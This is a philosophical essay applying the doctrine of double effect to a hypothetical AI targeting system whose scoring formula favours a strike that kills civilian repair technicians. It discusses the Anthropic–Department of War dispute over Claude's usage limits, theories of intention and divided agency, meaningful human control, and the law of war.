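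But the penalty covers only the harm of the deaths. If deaths help a plan succeed, that benefit is included in p, like any other increase in the chance of success. Compared with Plan A, Plan B gains 0.20 from the technicians' deaths and loses 0.06 as the penalty for them, so killing them is a net gain of 0.14 under the formula.

Suppose there were also a Plan C, which hits the radar and its backup generator across the road and kills three more passers-by. It has the same chance of success and the same number of deaths as Plan B, so it also scores 0.80. Double effect treats the two plans very differently, because Plan C gets its extra 0.20 from the loss of the generator. The designers would be applying the same penalty of 0.02 per death to the passers-by, whose deaths are a side effect, and to the technicians, whose deaths make Plan B work.

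Calculating p differently can distinguish the two plans, though no weight can. The designers could have built Bennett's test into the formula by programming the system to estimate each plan's chance of success as if every civilian were unharmed and went to work as usual, while still subtracting 0.02 for each expected death.

| Plan | p | d | Original score | p with all civilians unharmed | New score |
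|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Plan B now comes last. Plan C keeps its score because the generator is gone whether or not the passers-by survive.

The weight alone doesn't show that the designers intended anyone's death. Their reason for calculating p as they did matters more. If they knew about the alternative and rejected it because fewer missions would succeed, they chose to benefit from civilian deaths, and saying that they only set a weight is a poor excuse. If they never thought of it, they accepted deaths in general and overlooked the possibility that some would be useful. Even "accepted" may be too strong. They may have settled on 0.02 because the plans looked sensible in testing, in which case the number doesn't reflect any view about what a life is worth.

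### Usage limits as evidence of purpose

These designers at least knew they were building a targeting system. Leveringhaus defines a weapon as something designed to inflict harm, and contrasts it with a butter knife, which someone could use to stab you although nobody made it for that. A general-purpose AI model is more like the butter knife. Its developer may not know what an army does with it, so the developer's terms of supply are some of the best public evidence of how the developer intends it to be used.

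The lawsuit between Anthropic and the United States government, in which Camosy and other Catholic scholars filed their brief, grew out of a dispute about such terms. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, had looser terms than commercial customers. It could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

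On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no human involved, and would endanger American troops and civilians. He thought such weapons might one day "prove critical for our national defense", and he called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital. He also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

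The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied the same day that it wanted either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out. In a post reproduced in Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, he wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and would end the partnership if Anthropic refused. The next day, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected a single government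 mission.

The courts have since disagreed about the government's response. In August the California court held that the response was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority thought Anthropic's motives were irrelevant because the law's definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November Morse thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

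Neither court had to decide what Claude was for, and the limits are good evidence only that Anthropic did not intend two particular uses. The limit on weapons rests mostly on unreliability, so the company could lift it once models improved without changing its mind about anything else. That limit also would not rule out the radar strike. An operator approves Plan B, so a human is still involved. Amodei's worry is about systems that make mistakes, but the targeting system correctly predicts that killing the technicians will keep the radar silent.

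Inferring a purpose from the absence of limits would be just as risky. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions* reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the "any lawful purpose" terms. The companies may have wanted the work, or have trusted the law to rule out the worst uses. The department's refusal to accept a ban doesn't prove that Parnell's denial was false, since people often want to keep an option they have no plan to use.

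The limits were also only contractual. The California court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the department's prompts or change a model once the department was using it. If an officer had used Claude to find something like Plan B, Anthropic would probably not have known. Its published purposes would show that it hadn't intended the strike, but not whether anyone else had.

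A developer would be in a different position if it had a say in individual operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic had asked for an approval role. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policies. But if a developer did take such a call, learned why Plan B ranked first and said yes, it would be approving the deaths of three particular people for the sake of a day without the radar. Double effect would then apply to it as it would to a commander who knew the same facts.

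## The view that the commander's or deployer's intention counts

The designers finish their formula without knowing which radar the system will attack. The commander decides to use the system against this radar, beside this block, on this night. If she had decided otherwise, the technicians would have survived. It is therefore natural to apply double effect to her decision and to examine her intention.

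Double effect also weighs a harm against a good end, and the deployer is the one pursuing that end. The designers wanted a planning tool that works well in general, and the operator wants to do her job properly. Only the commander wants this radar silent and can say what a day without it is worth. The commander could also have given the job to a staff officer, picked another weapon or left the radar alone.

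Wood (2024) makes a similar point in a short reply to Isaac Taylor, who had discussed whether groups might be responsible for harm done by AI. Wood argues that, despite the hype about "autonomous" weapons, one or more people will almost always be obviously responsible for deploying them and for everything that follows. That is hard to dispute as a description of how armies work, but it is a claim about responsibility, and the tactical bomber is responsible for deaths he doesn't intend. The deployer's intention depends on what she decides and what she leaves to the machine.

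### What an order controls

Sparrow thought it unfair to blame commanders for an autonomous weapon's choices because their orders do not determine those choices. In reply, Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defines control. A commander controls an outcome if she could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't.

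By this standard, a commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls whether it bombs the compound. Himmelreich then considers a commander who sends a weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, with no communication during the mission. The weapon finds a legitimate target and bombs it. The commander doesn't control that bombing, because in a slightly different situation the same order would have led the weapon to another target or to none. He says she does control a broader outcome, in which the weapon is on patrol and may or may not bomb something.

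That sounds like very little control, since the broader outcome includes the case in which nothing happens. It amounts to control over a risk. Himmelreich thinks this is enough for her to be responsible, and he compares her to a killer who operates a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer can't control which of them dies, and nobody would excuse him for that reason. An outcome different from the one she hoped for doesn't excuse the commander either. If the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save a climber, and the climber and a ranger both die, he still has to explain why he took the risk, even if he deserves no blame. A commander also can't easily say that a mistake was unforeseeable, since armies test their weapons and nobody expects the weapons to be perfectly accurate.

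The order in the radar example also leaves several outcomes open. If the radar had been harder to repair and Plan A's chance of success had been 0.85, Plan A would have scored 0.81 and the system would have left the block alone. So the commander controls whether some plan within her limits goes ahead, but not whether it is Plan B. If she keeps the final approval instead of leaving it to the operator, however, then once the system proposes Plan B, the bombs will hit the block only if she says yes. She then controls that strike as fully as the officer who names the compound.

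But controlling a strike is different from intending what it does. The killer with two captives wants one of them dead, no matter which, while the commander wants the radar silenced and leaves open how that happens. Himmelreich accepts that the killer has bad intentions and the commander may have good ones. He can set this difference aside because he is asking who must answer for the harm, but someone applying double effect has to consider it.

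### Ends from one person, means from another

Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that philosophers worry too much about responsibility gaps because they picture the machine acting on its own. He distinguishes several grades of agency. A robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has the simplest kind, because it pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. A more advanced agent also follows rules, and a still more advanced one does so under a supervisor who can stop it. Only a responsible agent can discuss criticism of its actions and defend itself with reasons. Nyholm thinks self-driving cars and current military robots are supervised agents but not responsible ones.

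Nyholm treats these machines as partners in a joint activity that humans lead, since people set the machines' goals. He compares them to a small child who rakes leaves because a parent asked. In another example, an adult robs a bank with a child who carries the gun and does most of the work. The adult is responsible because he started the robbery and is supervising it. Similarly, the officers who set a military robot's goals, and would stop using it if it didn't achieve them, are responsible for what it does. Designers share that responsibility if they keep adjusting the robot to suit the officers. Nyholm accepts that none of this applies to machines that people can no longer control.

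His account gives some support to the deployer view, since the commander starts the collaboration and can end it. But the questions he suggests for locating responsibility include both who can stop the machine and who understands, at least roughly, how it works. The commander can stop it, while the designers are more likely to understand it. He also remarks, about a car whose manufacturer keeps updating it, that the traveller sets the end and the company determines the means.

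Applying double effect to the deployer alone creates a problem if the commander supplies the end and the system supplies the means. The terror bomber differs from the tactical bomber only in his means, so examining only the commander's intention would miss the part of the plan that the doctrine objects to.

### An intention too thin to fail

If asked what she intended, the commander would say that she wanted to silence the radar for a day by lawful means, with no more than five civilian deaths. Her plan doesn't rely on any of those deaths, so she meets the intention condition, as she did on the person-by-person view.

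Almost anyone with a respectable goal would also satisfy the intention condition, because the less an order specifies about how to achieve something, the less there is in it for the condition to forbid. A general who told a machine to win the war by lawful means would have a blameless plan, whatever the machine did next. The word "lawful" makes this worse, because if it is part of what she intends, every unlawful strike falls outside her intention by definition.

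An order can have more content than this. The commander in Himmelreich's patrol case intends the weapon to destroy legitimate targets, and that intention covers each tank the weapon finds, just as Tam's covered each combatant. The intention wouldn't cover surrendering soldiers the weapon mistook for legitimate targets. Himmelreich calls that an error of belief, and contrasts it with an error of intent, in which a weapon sets out to attack people it knows are not legitimate targets. He says the commander takes the risk of both.

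The system correctly counted the technicians as civilians, subtracted 0.06 for their deaths, and did what its formula required, so Plan B resulted from neither a false belief nor a malfunction. The commander intended some lawful strike to silence the radar. She did not intend this strike on these people, but nothing in her order excluded it.

The commander might have given a staff officer an equally short order, relying on a decent officer to know that some ways of silencing a radar are out of the question. She can't rely on a machine for that unless somebody has built in those limits. So it is reasonable to expect her to specify more when she gives an order to a machine, for instance which kinds of target it may attack and whether a plan may depend on harm to civilians. If she thinks of the second question and decides to leave it to the scores, she has a conditional intention, like the design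 team that left the matter to its formula. If the question never occurs to her, she may be careless, but she doesn't intend the deaths.

### How much she has to know

A method can be a deployer's means even if she doesn't understand every detail of it. An officer who orders an artillery strike may know nothing about ballistics, but the explosion is still her means of destroying the target. But it would be absurd to say that a deployer intends everything a device does, including things that nobody could have told her about.

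The commander needs to know whether anybody's death helps the plan succeed, but she doesn't need to know the formula. A commander could recite the formula without ever having heard of the repair technicians, and she would be no closer to intending their deaths. Another might never have seen the formula but would know enough if an aide had told her that Plan B works better because it kills them. The system could show her each plan's chance of success with all civilians unharmed, which for Plan B is 0.70 instead of 0.90.

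A list of targets is less useful than that figure. The list would show that Plan B hits the block, but a Plan D might hit only the radar, at an hour when the three technicians are working on it. The same five people would die, so Plan D would have the same chance of success as Plan B and would also score 0.80. The commander would see only the radar listed and have no reason to ask questions. Yet the system would prefer that hour only because the technicians would be there. If she chose the hour herself for that reason, she would be like McMahan's terror bomber, who attacks a real military facility in order to destroy the hospital next door.

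Himmelreich thinks we should expect more foresight from people when the stakes are higher and when their role is to make decisions that affect others. So a commander who never asks how her plans work may well be at fault, but it doesn't follow that she intends what she would have learned by asking.

### The law as a comparison

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, forbids making civilians the object of an attack, a rule close to the intention condition of double effect. It also forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. This proportionality rule is close to the fourth condition.

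The commander's limit of five expected deaths is a crude version of the proportionality rule. Nothing in her order corresponds to the ban on attacking civilians, so it permits Plan B. The system treats the technicians' deaths as incidental harm, although the plan makes the technicians themselves a target. Even if repairing a radar is a military activity, the sleeping technicians are still protected, because under the protocol civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

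Plan D is harder for a lawyer to condemn. The object of the attack is the radar, so the technicians' deaths look incidental. The lawyer would probably ask whether five deaths were excessive and whether the commander could have spared anyone by striking at another hour, since the protocol also requires feasible precautions. Double effect directly prohibits choosing the hour in order to kill the technicians.

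Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person is normally guilty of a crime only if she acts with intent and knowledge. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. This is broader than intention in double effect, because it includes deaths that the tactical bomber is sure he will cause. He is still not guilty of attacking civilians, because that crime requires intentionally *directing* an attack against them, and he directs his at a military target. A separate crime covers the harm he causes as a side effect, that of launching an attack in the knowledge that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive.

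Lawyers have disagreed about whether recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for guilt. In 2007, pre-trial judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga held that Article 30 could include someone who accepts the risk of a result. Later judges at the court rejected that reading, and in 2014 its appeals chamber held that the article requires virtual certainty of the result. But when the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, it had held that someone could be guilty of attacking civilians through recklessness.

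The standard would matter for a commander who knew that her system sometimes recommended killing civilians because their deaths would be useful, and who used it anyway without checking its recommendations. She might be guilty by the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, but prosecutors would struggle to convict her under Article 30. Under double effect, taking that risk wouldn't by itself mean that she intended the deaths, though she could still fail the proportionality condition or the duty to minimise harm.

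### What governments ask of the person who decides

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reissued American policy on these weapons, which dates from 2012. The directive requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every strike. A commander can exercise her judgment when she deploys the weapon, which fits the view that her decision is the one to examine.

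*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The 90 days ran out in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. CSIS wants the new version to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that do the damage.

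A United Nations group of government experts worked for three years on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, a human should assess whether the weapon's effects are legal, and the people responsible for its use should be able to anticipate and control those effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon also should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

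Limits on the types of target would make a thin order more specific, because the commander would have to choose part of the means herself. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This limit, tighter than the one in the later draft, would exclude the block in Plan B but not the radar in Plan D. The ICRC also urged states to keep the draft's requirements that such weapons be predictable, traceable and explainable. Explainability would help with Plan D more than anything else in these documents, provided that the explanation included what the deaths were for.

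The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of preparatory talks held the following week, the experts' chair said that the report keeps a requirement of human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been cut. Russia wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye insisted that the words "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

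States then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The United States was expected to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty, although the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of one (Edwards 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

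Even a strong treaty might not apply to the radar example. The American directive and the UN draft both define an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The operator approves Plan B, so the targeting system probably falls outside both definitions. The American requirement of human judgement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, but an operator who sees only "Plan B, within limits" has very little to judge.

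### The radar strike, before and after the commander is told

On this view, the strike meets the intention condition if the commander doesn't know why Plan B scored higher. Only the commander's intention counts, so the designers' reasons for their formula and the operator's reasons for approving the plan make no difference.

The deployer view also gives an odd result if a staff officer recommends Plan B because it kills the technicians, and the commander approves it without learning why. Unlike the person-by-person view, it treats the officer and the machine alike, but only by ignoring the officer's plan to kill three people. Its defenders could say that a human subordinate must also answer for his own intention, in which case the officer would fail the condition and the machine would not.

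If the commander learns the reason before she approves the strike, she could choose Plan A and accept a 30% chance of failure instead of 10%. She could also ask the system for plans that would work equally well if every civilian survived. If she still chooses Plan B because it is more likely to succeed, she fails the intention condition, as she would on the person-by-person view.

She might reply that she chose Plan B because it ranked first and she always follows the ranking. But she follows the rankings because she believes that a high score reflects a good chance of success with acceptable harm, and she knows that Plan B ranks first because of the deaths. If she thought the technicians would survive and repair the radar, she would see no reason to prefer Plan B, whatever its rank. So in following the ranking, she chooses the plan for the advantage that the deaths bring.

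If she learns the reason only after the strike, that doesn't change what she intended that night. But she now knows that the system will use civilian deaths when they raise a plan's score by enough. If she orders it to strike another radar under the same limit of five, without forbidding such plans or checking for them, she can no longer say that the possibility hadn't occurred to her.

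## The view that a purpose passes from the one who decides to the one who acts

Suppose again that a staff officer recommends Plan B because it kills the technicians, and that the commander approves it without learning why. On the deployer view the officer's reason doesn't count, and on the person-by-person view it counts only against him. But he chose the strike, and the commander and the operator only carried out his choice, so one could argue that his reason should also count when we judge what they did.

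A theory by the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward supports this argument. He distinguishes the deliberative function of agency, which is weighing the options and choosing one, from the executory function, which is carrying out the choice. One person normally does both, but a person can hand the executory function to someone else. The first person is then the deliberator and the second is the executor.

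### The captain and the pilot

Bazargan-Forward (2023), in *Ulterior Motives and Moral Injury in War*, illustrates the theory with a variation on the tactical bomber. A captain orders a pilot to bomb a munitions factory. The raid will help to end an unjust war, and although the explosion will also kill dozens of civilians in a nearby village, the benefit is large enough to justify it. The pilot flies the raid to destroy the factory, but the captain ordered it because he wants the villagers dead. The theory connects his wish to her act like this:

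1. The captain considers the raid and decides in favour of it because it will kill the villagers.
2. He orders the pilot to fly it. She accepts his authority, so the order gives her what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called a protected reason. This is a reason to do as he says, combined with a reason to disregard some of the considerations against doing it.
3. The order settles the matter for her, so his reasoning now has the function of guiding her conduct, and her conduct has the function of carrying out his reasoning.
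4. Anyone who asks why she dropped the bomb therefore needs to know the captain's reasons as well as hers.
5. Since he wanted the villagers dead, killing them was a purpose of her raid, even though she didn't intend it and may never find out.

Bazargan-Forward thinks a victim is entitled to ask the pilot what part, if any, the victim's life played in the decision. The pilot can't give a full answer without mentioning the captain.

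The theory depends on the captain's authority. In an example Bazargan-Forward takes from McMahan, a terrorist rigs your phone so that a bomb goes off when you next answer a call. He has used you, but you can truthfully deny that killing anyone was your purpose, because he had no authority over you. Bazargan-Forward published the full theory in a 2022 book, *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability*. Its chapter *Establishing a Division of Agential Labor* argues that promises, requests, agreements and shared projects can divide the two jobs as orders do. It also argues that even immoral ones give the executor a practical reason, though not a moral one.

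In the staff officer case, whose purpose counts depends on how the commander treats his recommendation. If she weighs it for herself, she is the one who decides, and her purpose in the strike is to silence the radar. If she treats his choice as final, he is in practice deciding for her, although she outranks him. His purpose would then arguably pass to her approval and to the operator's launch.

Saying that the pilot or the operator acted wrongly is a further claim, since neither intended the harm. But Bazargan-Forward holds that an acquired purpose can affect whether the executor's act is permissible. One of his examples is a manager who promotes a man for his excellent work, under an owner who wants men promoted ahead of women. He is more cautious about soldiers. He thinks a soldier can permissibly fight in a just war that her leaders started for political gain, although probably not in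 one with manifestly evil aims. She may still feel that she has betrayed her principles if she was willing to kill only to prevent worse killing.

### Payton's objection

Payton (2024), in *Divided agency, manipulation, and regret*, objects that neither of two ways of reading the theory gives Bazargan-Forward what he needs. On the natural reading, the executor literally acts on the deliberator's reasons. This is hard to believe about the pilot. People act on a reason when they see something in favour of an act and do it because of that, but the pilot doesn't know that the captain wants the villagers dead, and she would see nothing in favour of killing them even if she knew. Payton also doubts that this is Bazargan-Forward's considered view. The captain and pilot case supports this doubt, because there Bazargan-Forward distinguishes the purpose of the pilot's conduct from her own motives.

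On the other understanding, the pilot acts for her own reasons, and her act has the function of carrying out the captain's purpose. Payton argues that this doesn't seem to support Bazargan-Forward's moral judgements, either about whether the executor acts permissibly or about her character. This is a clear difficulty if, as McMahan thinks, the intention condition limits a choice that somebody is about to make, because the pilot could examine her plan thoroughly without finding the captain's purpose in it.

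A defender of the literal reading might appeal to Roth (2004), who argues in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments* that people who act together must be able to act directly on each other's intentions, much as they act on their own. Perhaps the pilot does act directly on the captain's intention that she bomb the factory, but his order conveys only that intention to her, not his reason for having it.

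Payton concludes that the divided-agency model needs replacing. Lusson's *Vicarious Actions and Social Teleology* (2021) had already offered a less demanding model. Lusson says that someone acts vicariously when she responds to a demand from a person who knew that the demand would probably succeed. We can then explain her act by that person's purposes as well as her own. We can explain the raid this way without having to say that the pilot did wrong.

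Blomberg (2024), in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, raises a different objection to the theory. In one of Bazargan-Forward's examples, an athlete called Contender hires a thug called Goon to maim her rival before an Olympic competition. Suppose Goon forgets the agreement, then maims the rival because she insulted him in the street, without realising who she is. On Bazargan-Forward's theory, the purpose of the assault is still to help Contender win, because the agreement is in force and Goon has fulfilled it. Blomberg replies that Contender's reason did nothing to explain the assault. Similarly, someone might decide to go to the gym to sleep better, forget the decision, and go the following week because a poster makes him want a six-pack. He isn't exercising in order to sleep better. Blomberg concludes that a purpose passes only if the deliberator's reason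 causes the executor's act in the right way.

In *Reasons and Luck*, Bernstein worries about what the theory implies for well-meaning executors. She imagines Sangheeta, who joins a sexist firm as a manager to improve it from within. The firm wants her to promote a few women so that it won't look sexist, but she promotes them because they are well qualified. If the firm's purpose carries over to whatever she does for it, she acts wrongly. This result does seem to count against letting a deliberator's purpose determine whether an executor acts permissibly.

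The part of the theory about deliberators survives these objections better. The captain has to answer for the raid and also for its being, among other things, a way of killing villagers. He fails the intention condition. The pilot passes, as she would on the person-by-person view, although what she later learns about the captain may give her good reason to wish she had never served under him.

### When a person decides and a machine carries it out

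A targeting system can't be an executor in Bazargan-Forward's sense, because an executor agrees to her role and treats the deliberator's word as a reason to act, and the system does neither.

But many things have purposes without accepting orders, because people use them for something. Blomberg gives the example of phoning a friend at 5:30 in the morning so that the friend won't miss a train. The caller gives the phone's buzzing the purpose of waking the friend, much as someone who uses a stone as a paperweight gives it that purpose. In the same way, a commander who uses a system to silence a radar gives the strike that purpose. She needs to cause the strike with that aim, but she doesn't need the system's agreement.

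Bazargan-Forward thinks that when a purpose passes by agreement, the person who decided can change it without contacting the person who acts. In his version of the Olympic case, Contender finds out that somebody will kill her rival unless the rival stays out of the competition. If Contender now wants the rival maimed to save her life, Goon's assault acquires that purpose. Blomberg doubts that this is possible even between people, and it plainly isn't possible when a purpose passes to an object by use. He imagines throwing a stone at a neighbour's kitchen window out of spite and noticing, while the stone is in the air, that the kitchen is on fire. The thrower can't turn his act of spite into a warning by thinking of it differently.

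The same is true of a missile. If a commander fires one at the block to kill the technicians, and learns a few seconds later that the enemy keeps rockets in the cellar, the launch doesn't become an attack on the rockets. But if she can still abort the strike, she has a new decision to make, and she could let the missile continue in order to destroy the rockets.

The purpose that passes by use also contains only what the user puts into it, so in the radar example it contains no more than the commander's order. If a staff officer had chosen Plan B for her, there would also be the officer's bad purpose to pass on.

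### When a machine selects and a person carries it out

Armies already use software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The radar strike is similar, since the operator launches a plan that the system has picked. In both cases, the machine chooses and the person carries out the choice. If the machine has no reasons of its own, it is unclear whose reasons the person is acting on.

A machine's recommendation wouldn't pass a purpose to the person who follows it, even if the machine somehow had one. A recommended target on a screen is a form of advice, and Bazargan-Forward thinks that advice doesn't transfer purposes. In one of his cases, a drug dealer who wants to put another dealer out of business persuades someone to steal that dealer's supply. The thief doesn't acquire the persuader's purpose, because advice gives him no protected reason to follow it.

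The operator may well have a protected reason if her orders are to approve any plan within limits unless she sees an obvious mistake, but that reason comes from whoever gave the orders. So if the technicians' families ask why they died, the operator can refer them to the commander, and the commander can say that she wanted the radar silenced and the system ranked this plan first. That explains why there was a strike, but not why the bombs hit the block. They hit it because of the extra 0.20, and nobody took the technicians' deaths as a reason to do anything.

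Bernstein thinks that authority may be more common than Bazargan-Forward allows. She describes Alexia, a nineteen-year-old who sees so much propaganda against people from the Balkans on TikTok that she starts to discriminate against them. Bernstein suggests that people can in effect grant authority to an algorithm, and that if the theory needs a human source, we can trace the algorithm back to its programmers and the company's founders. By that standard, an operator who never rejects a recommendation has probably granted the targeting system authority. But tracing the system back to people doesn't lead to anyone with a bad purpose, because nobody behind it wanted the technicians dead. In Alexia's case, somebody who made the videos presumably did want viewers to distrust people from the Balkans.

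*Inscrutable processes*, by Ferreira, is more relaxed about following guidance that we can't explain. Ferreira calls following guidance "knowing conformity" when we understand what justifies it, and "mere conformity" when we know only what to do. A child who stays away from a hot stove because her parents told her to is as safe as one who understands burns. Patients depend on doctors in the same way, and this division of labour lets people achieve far more than they could alone. Ferreira assumes that an inscrutable process achieves the ends people use it for, and thinks we can judge it only by whether it does.

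This is a good defence of patients, but outcomes can't show whether a plan meets the intention condition. Plan B and Plan C, which destroys the backup generator, look equally good when judged by their outcomes. They differ only in whether the deaths help achieve the goal, which a mere conformer doesn't know.

The operator's ignorance is also easier to fix than the kind that mainly concerns Ferreira, which comes from algorithms with too many factors for anyone to follow. The targeting system's rule has only two terms, and the operator doesn't know why Plan B ranked first because nobody put that information on her screen.

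Suppose somebody does put it there, and she launches the strike anyway because she was ordered to. She might say that she would have launched any plan within limits, whether or not the deaths were useful, so the deaths play no part in her own plan. She may be right, in which case she passes the intention condition. But her orders don't make the strike permissible. Bazargan-Forward himself says that a superior who orders something wrong keeps his practical authority but has no moral authority to demand it. She knows that the only advantage of hitting the block comes from killing the people in it, and following orders is no better an excuse when a machine picked the target.

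### Tracking and tracing

One can also ask what would keep a machine's act under human control, rather than how a human purpose gets into it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. On that theory, a person controls what she does if the process that leads to her act is her own and responds well enough to reasons. An agoraphobic who can't go outside to help someone in the street recognises the reason to go, but her behaviour doesn't respond to it. The paper extends the theory to machines by treating a system as part of the process through which people act, and it proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

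The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The system must also behave differently when those reasons or facts are different, so getting the right answer once isn't enough. For example, one program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but researchers noticed that it was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

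The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that people may justifiably hold her to account for those effects. As with the driver who has epilepsy, responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice.

We can test the radar example for tracking by changing only who sleeps in the block. If the technicians are sleeping somewhere else, they can repair the radar in the morning.

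| Who sleeps in the block | p | d | Score for hitting the radar and the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.70 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Three shopkeepers | 0.70 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Three technicians | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 |

The formula rates the block as a worse target when three shopkeepers are there, as it should, but as a better one when three technicians are there, although they are civilians too. It is like the program that looked for snow. Civilian deaths rarely help a mission, so a rule that subtracts something for each death will usually behave as if it respected civilians. It does not at this radar site, where the technicians' deaths would help the mission.

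Whether the system fails the tracking condition depends on which reasons matter. If only the chance of success and the number of deaths matter, it tracks them perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the choice of reasons to be settled case by case and accept that people may disagree about it. But they also expect a weapon to track the reasoning that the law of war requires, including the distinction between civilians and combatants. The system fails by that standard because it uses the distinction only when counting the dead, not when ranking the plans. It also fails for anyone who accepts the intention condition, because it doesn't distinguish Plan B from Plan C.

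The tracing condition is harder to apply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the programmers know a system's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept it without knowing the limits. Such a system is outside meaningful human control because nobody understands both its limits and their own responsibility for its use. The radar example looks very similar. But the condition requires only that somebody be *in a position* to understand both. If the commander could have read the formula in a manual, she probably meets the condition, even though she didn't read it and nobody knew why Plan B came first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that operators have a duty to check such things and that designers have a duty to make checking possible, so a screen that shows only "Plan B, within limits" would count against the designers.

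A system can meet both conditions and still do something terrible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this with the example of a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because of the advantage it gives her. The weapon responds to her reasons, and the attack traces back to her. Likewise, a commander who understood the formula and used it to find repair crews would fully control the strike, but she would plainly fail the intention condition.

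Calculating p as if every civilian were unharmed would protect the technicians better. The block would then score the same whether technicians or shopkeepers slept there. Plan D, the strike on the radar timed to catch the technicians at work, would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, below Plan A. The scores would reflect the reason that matters to double effect, whether or not the commander had thought of it.

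## The view that the organisation's intention counts

In the radar example, no individual knows both the designers' formula and the fact that repair technicians sleep in the block. The army, however, has both, because it runs the formula on its own computers and its intelligence files record who lives where. If an army can have intentions, we could apply double effect to its intentions, and it would no longer matter that each person knew only part of this information.

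Zohar (2007), in *Double Effect and Double Intention*, defends a view of this kind in reply to McMahan. He agrees with much of McMahan's analysis but thinks it misleading to assess war only as a set of individual acts, because wars are also conflicts between nations that act through their armies. McMahan contrasts his individualism with collectivist views that, as he describes them, leave no room for individual responsibility. Zohar does not think we must choose between them, and wants to add a collective description of the same events while keeping individual choice and responsibility. He remarks that terms such as "air force" and "tactical bombing" already presuppose a collective.

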